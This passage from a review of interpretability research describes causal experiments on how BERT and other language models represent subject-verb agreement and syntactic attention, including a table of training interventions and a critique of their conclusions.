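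A single set of directions that works for many subjects is close to what the rule account means by a category. But the sentences all followed one template with familiar nouns, and "is" and "are" are among the most common verb forms in English. Hao and Linzen did not test rare verbs or verbs with one dominant form, where Wei and colleagues found that BERT's mistakes are concentrated. Setting *α* = 5 also moves vectors to the opposite side, four times as far out as they started, which may be further than any natural sentence would put them. Smaller values gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

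### Syntactic attention during training

Interventions on a finished network have a further weakness. Removing a structure may do damage even if the network could have learned the task without it, because the structure formed early in training and became entangled with the rest. For this reason, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened while BERT was still learning.

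Chen and colleagues studied attention heads, the units within each layer that determine how much information from every other word goes into each word's vector. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the one linking a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, and they measured it by how often the best head for each relation pointed to the right word.

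They pretrained BERT-base three times and observed the same sequence in each run. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in error between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, accuracy on the minimal pairs in BLiMP also jumped. To test whether the later jump depended on the earlier one, they added a term to the training error:

error = error on hidden words + *λ* Σ (largest attention weight between two linked words)

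The sum runs over all pairs of linked words. A positive *λ* penalises attention between them and a negative one rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of standard language tasks for fine-tuned models.

| Syntactic attention | Error on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
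| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that BERT uses syntactic attention as it learns, but their conclusion that this attention is necessary for BERT to develop its grammatical abilities is too strong. The model trained with this attention suppressed kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over chance on BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.50. The penalty also discourages attention between linked words for any purpose, and a verb's object matters for meaning as well as for grammar.

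Their other findings suggest that more syntactic attention is not always better. Encouraging it made BERT worse at filling blanks without improving its grammar, and copies of BERT with more of it did not score better. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training helped a little, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the early pause lets BERT learn useful associations between words that syntactic attention would otherwise crowd out. After a long suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention no longer occurred.

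### Causal studies of other models

Most causal work on grammar from 2025 and 2026, including *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), is on models that predict the next word. A common method is to run the model on two sentences that differ only in the subject and verb form, copy the output of one attention head from one run into the other, and check whether the predicted verb changes. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses this method to compare which heads matter for agreement in different languages.

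Small networks trained on artificial data make it easier to measure the difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a two-layer network trained on template sentences got subject-verb agreement right over 99% of the time, with up to three distracting nouns. Blocking the attention link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information took another route. A probe could reliably read whether the subject was singular or plural, even in unfamiliar kinds of sentence, but a probe for how many distracting nouns there were worked only on sentences like those it was trained on.

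Interventions can also show whether a model represents grammatical structure independently of the words in a sentence. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers transferred information about sentence structure from one sentence to another. The effect was stronger when both subjects were living, or both non-living, than when one was living and the other was not. If the model represented structure independently of the words, this difference would not appear.
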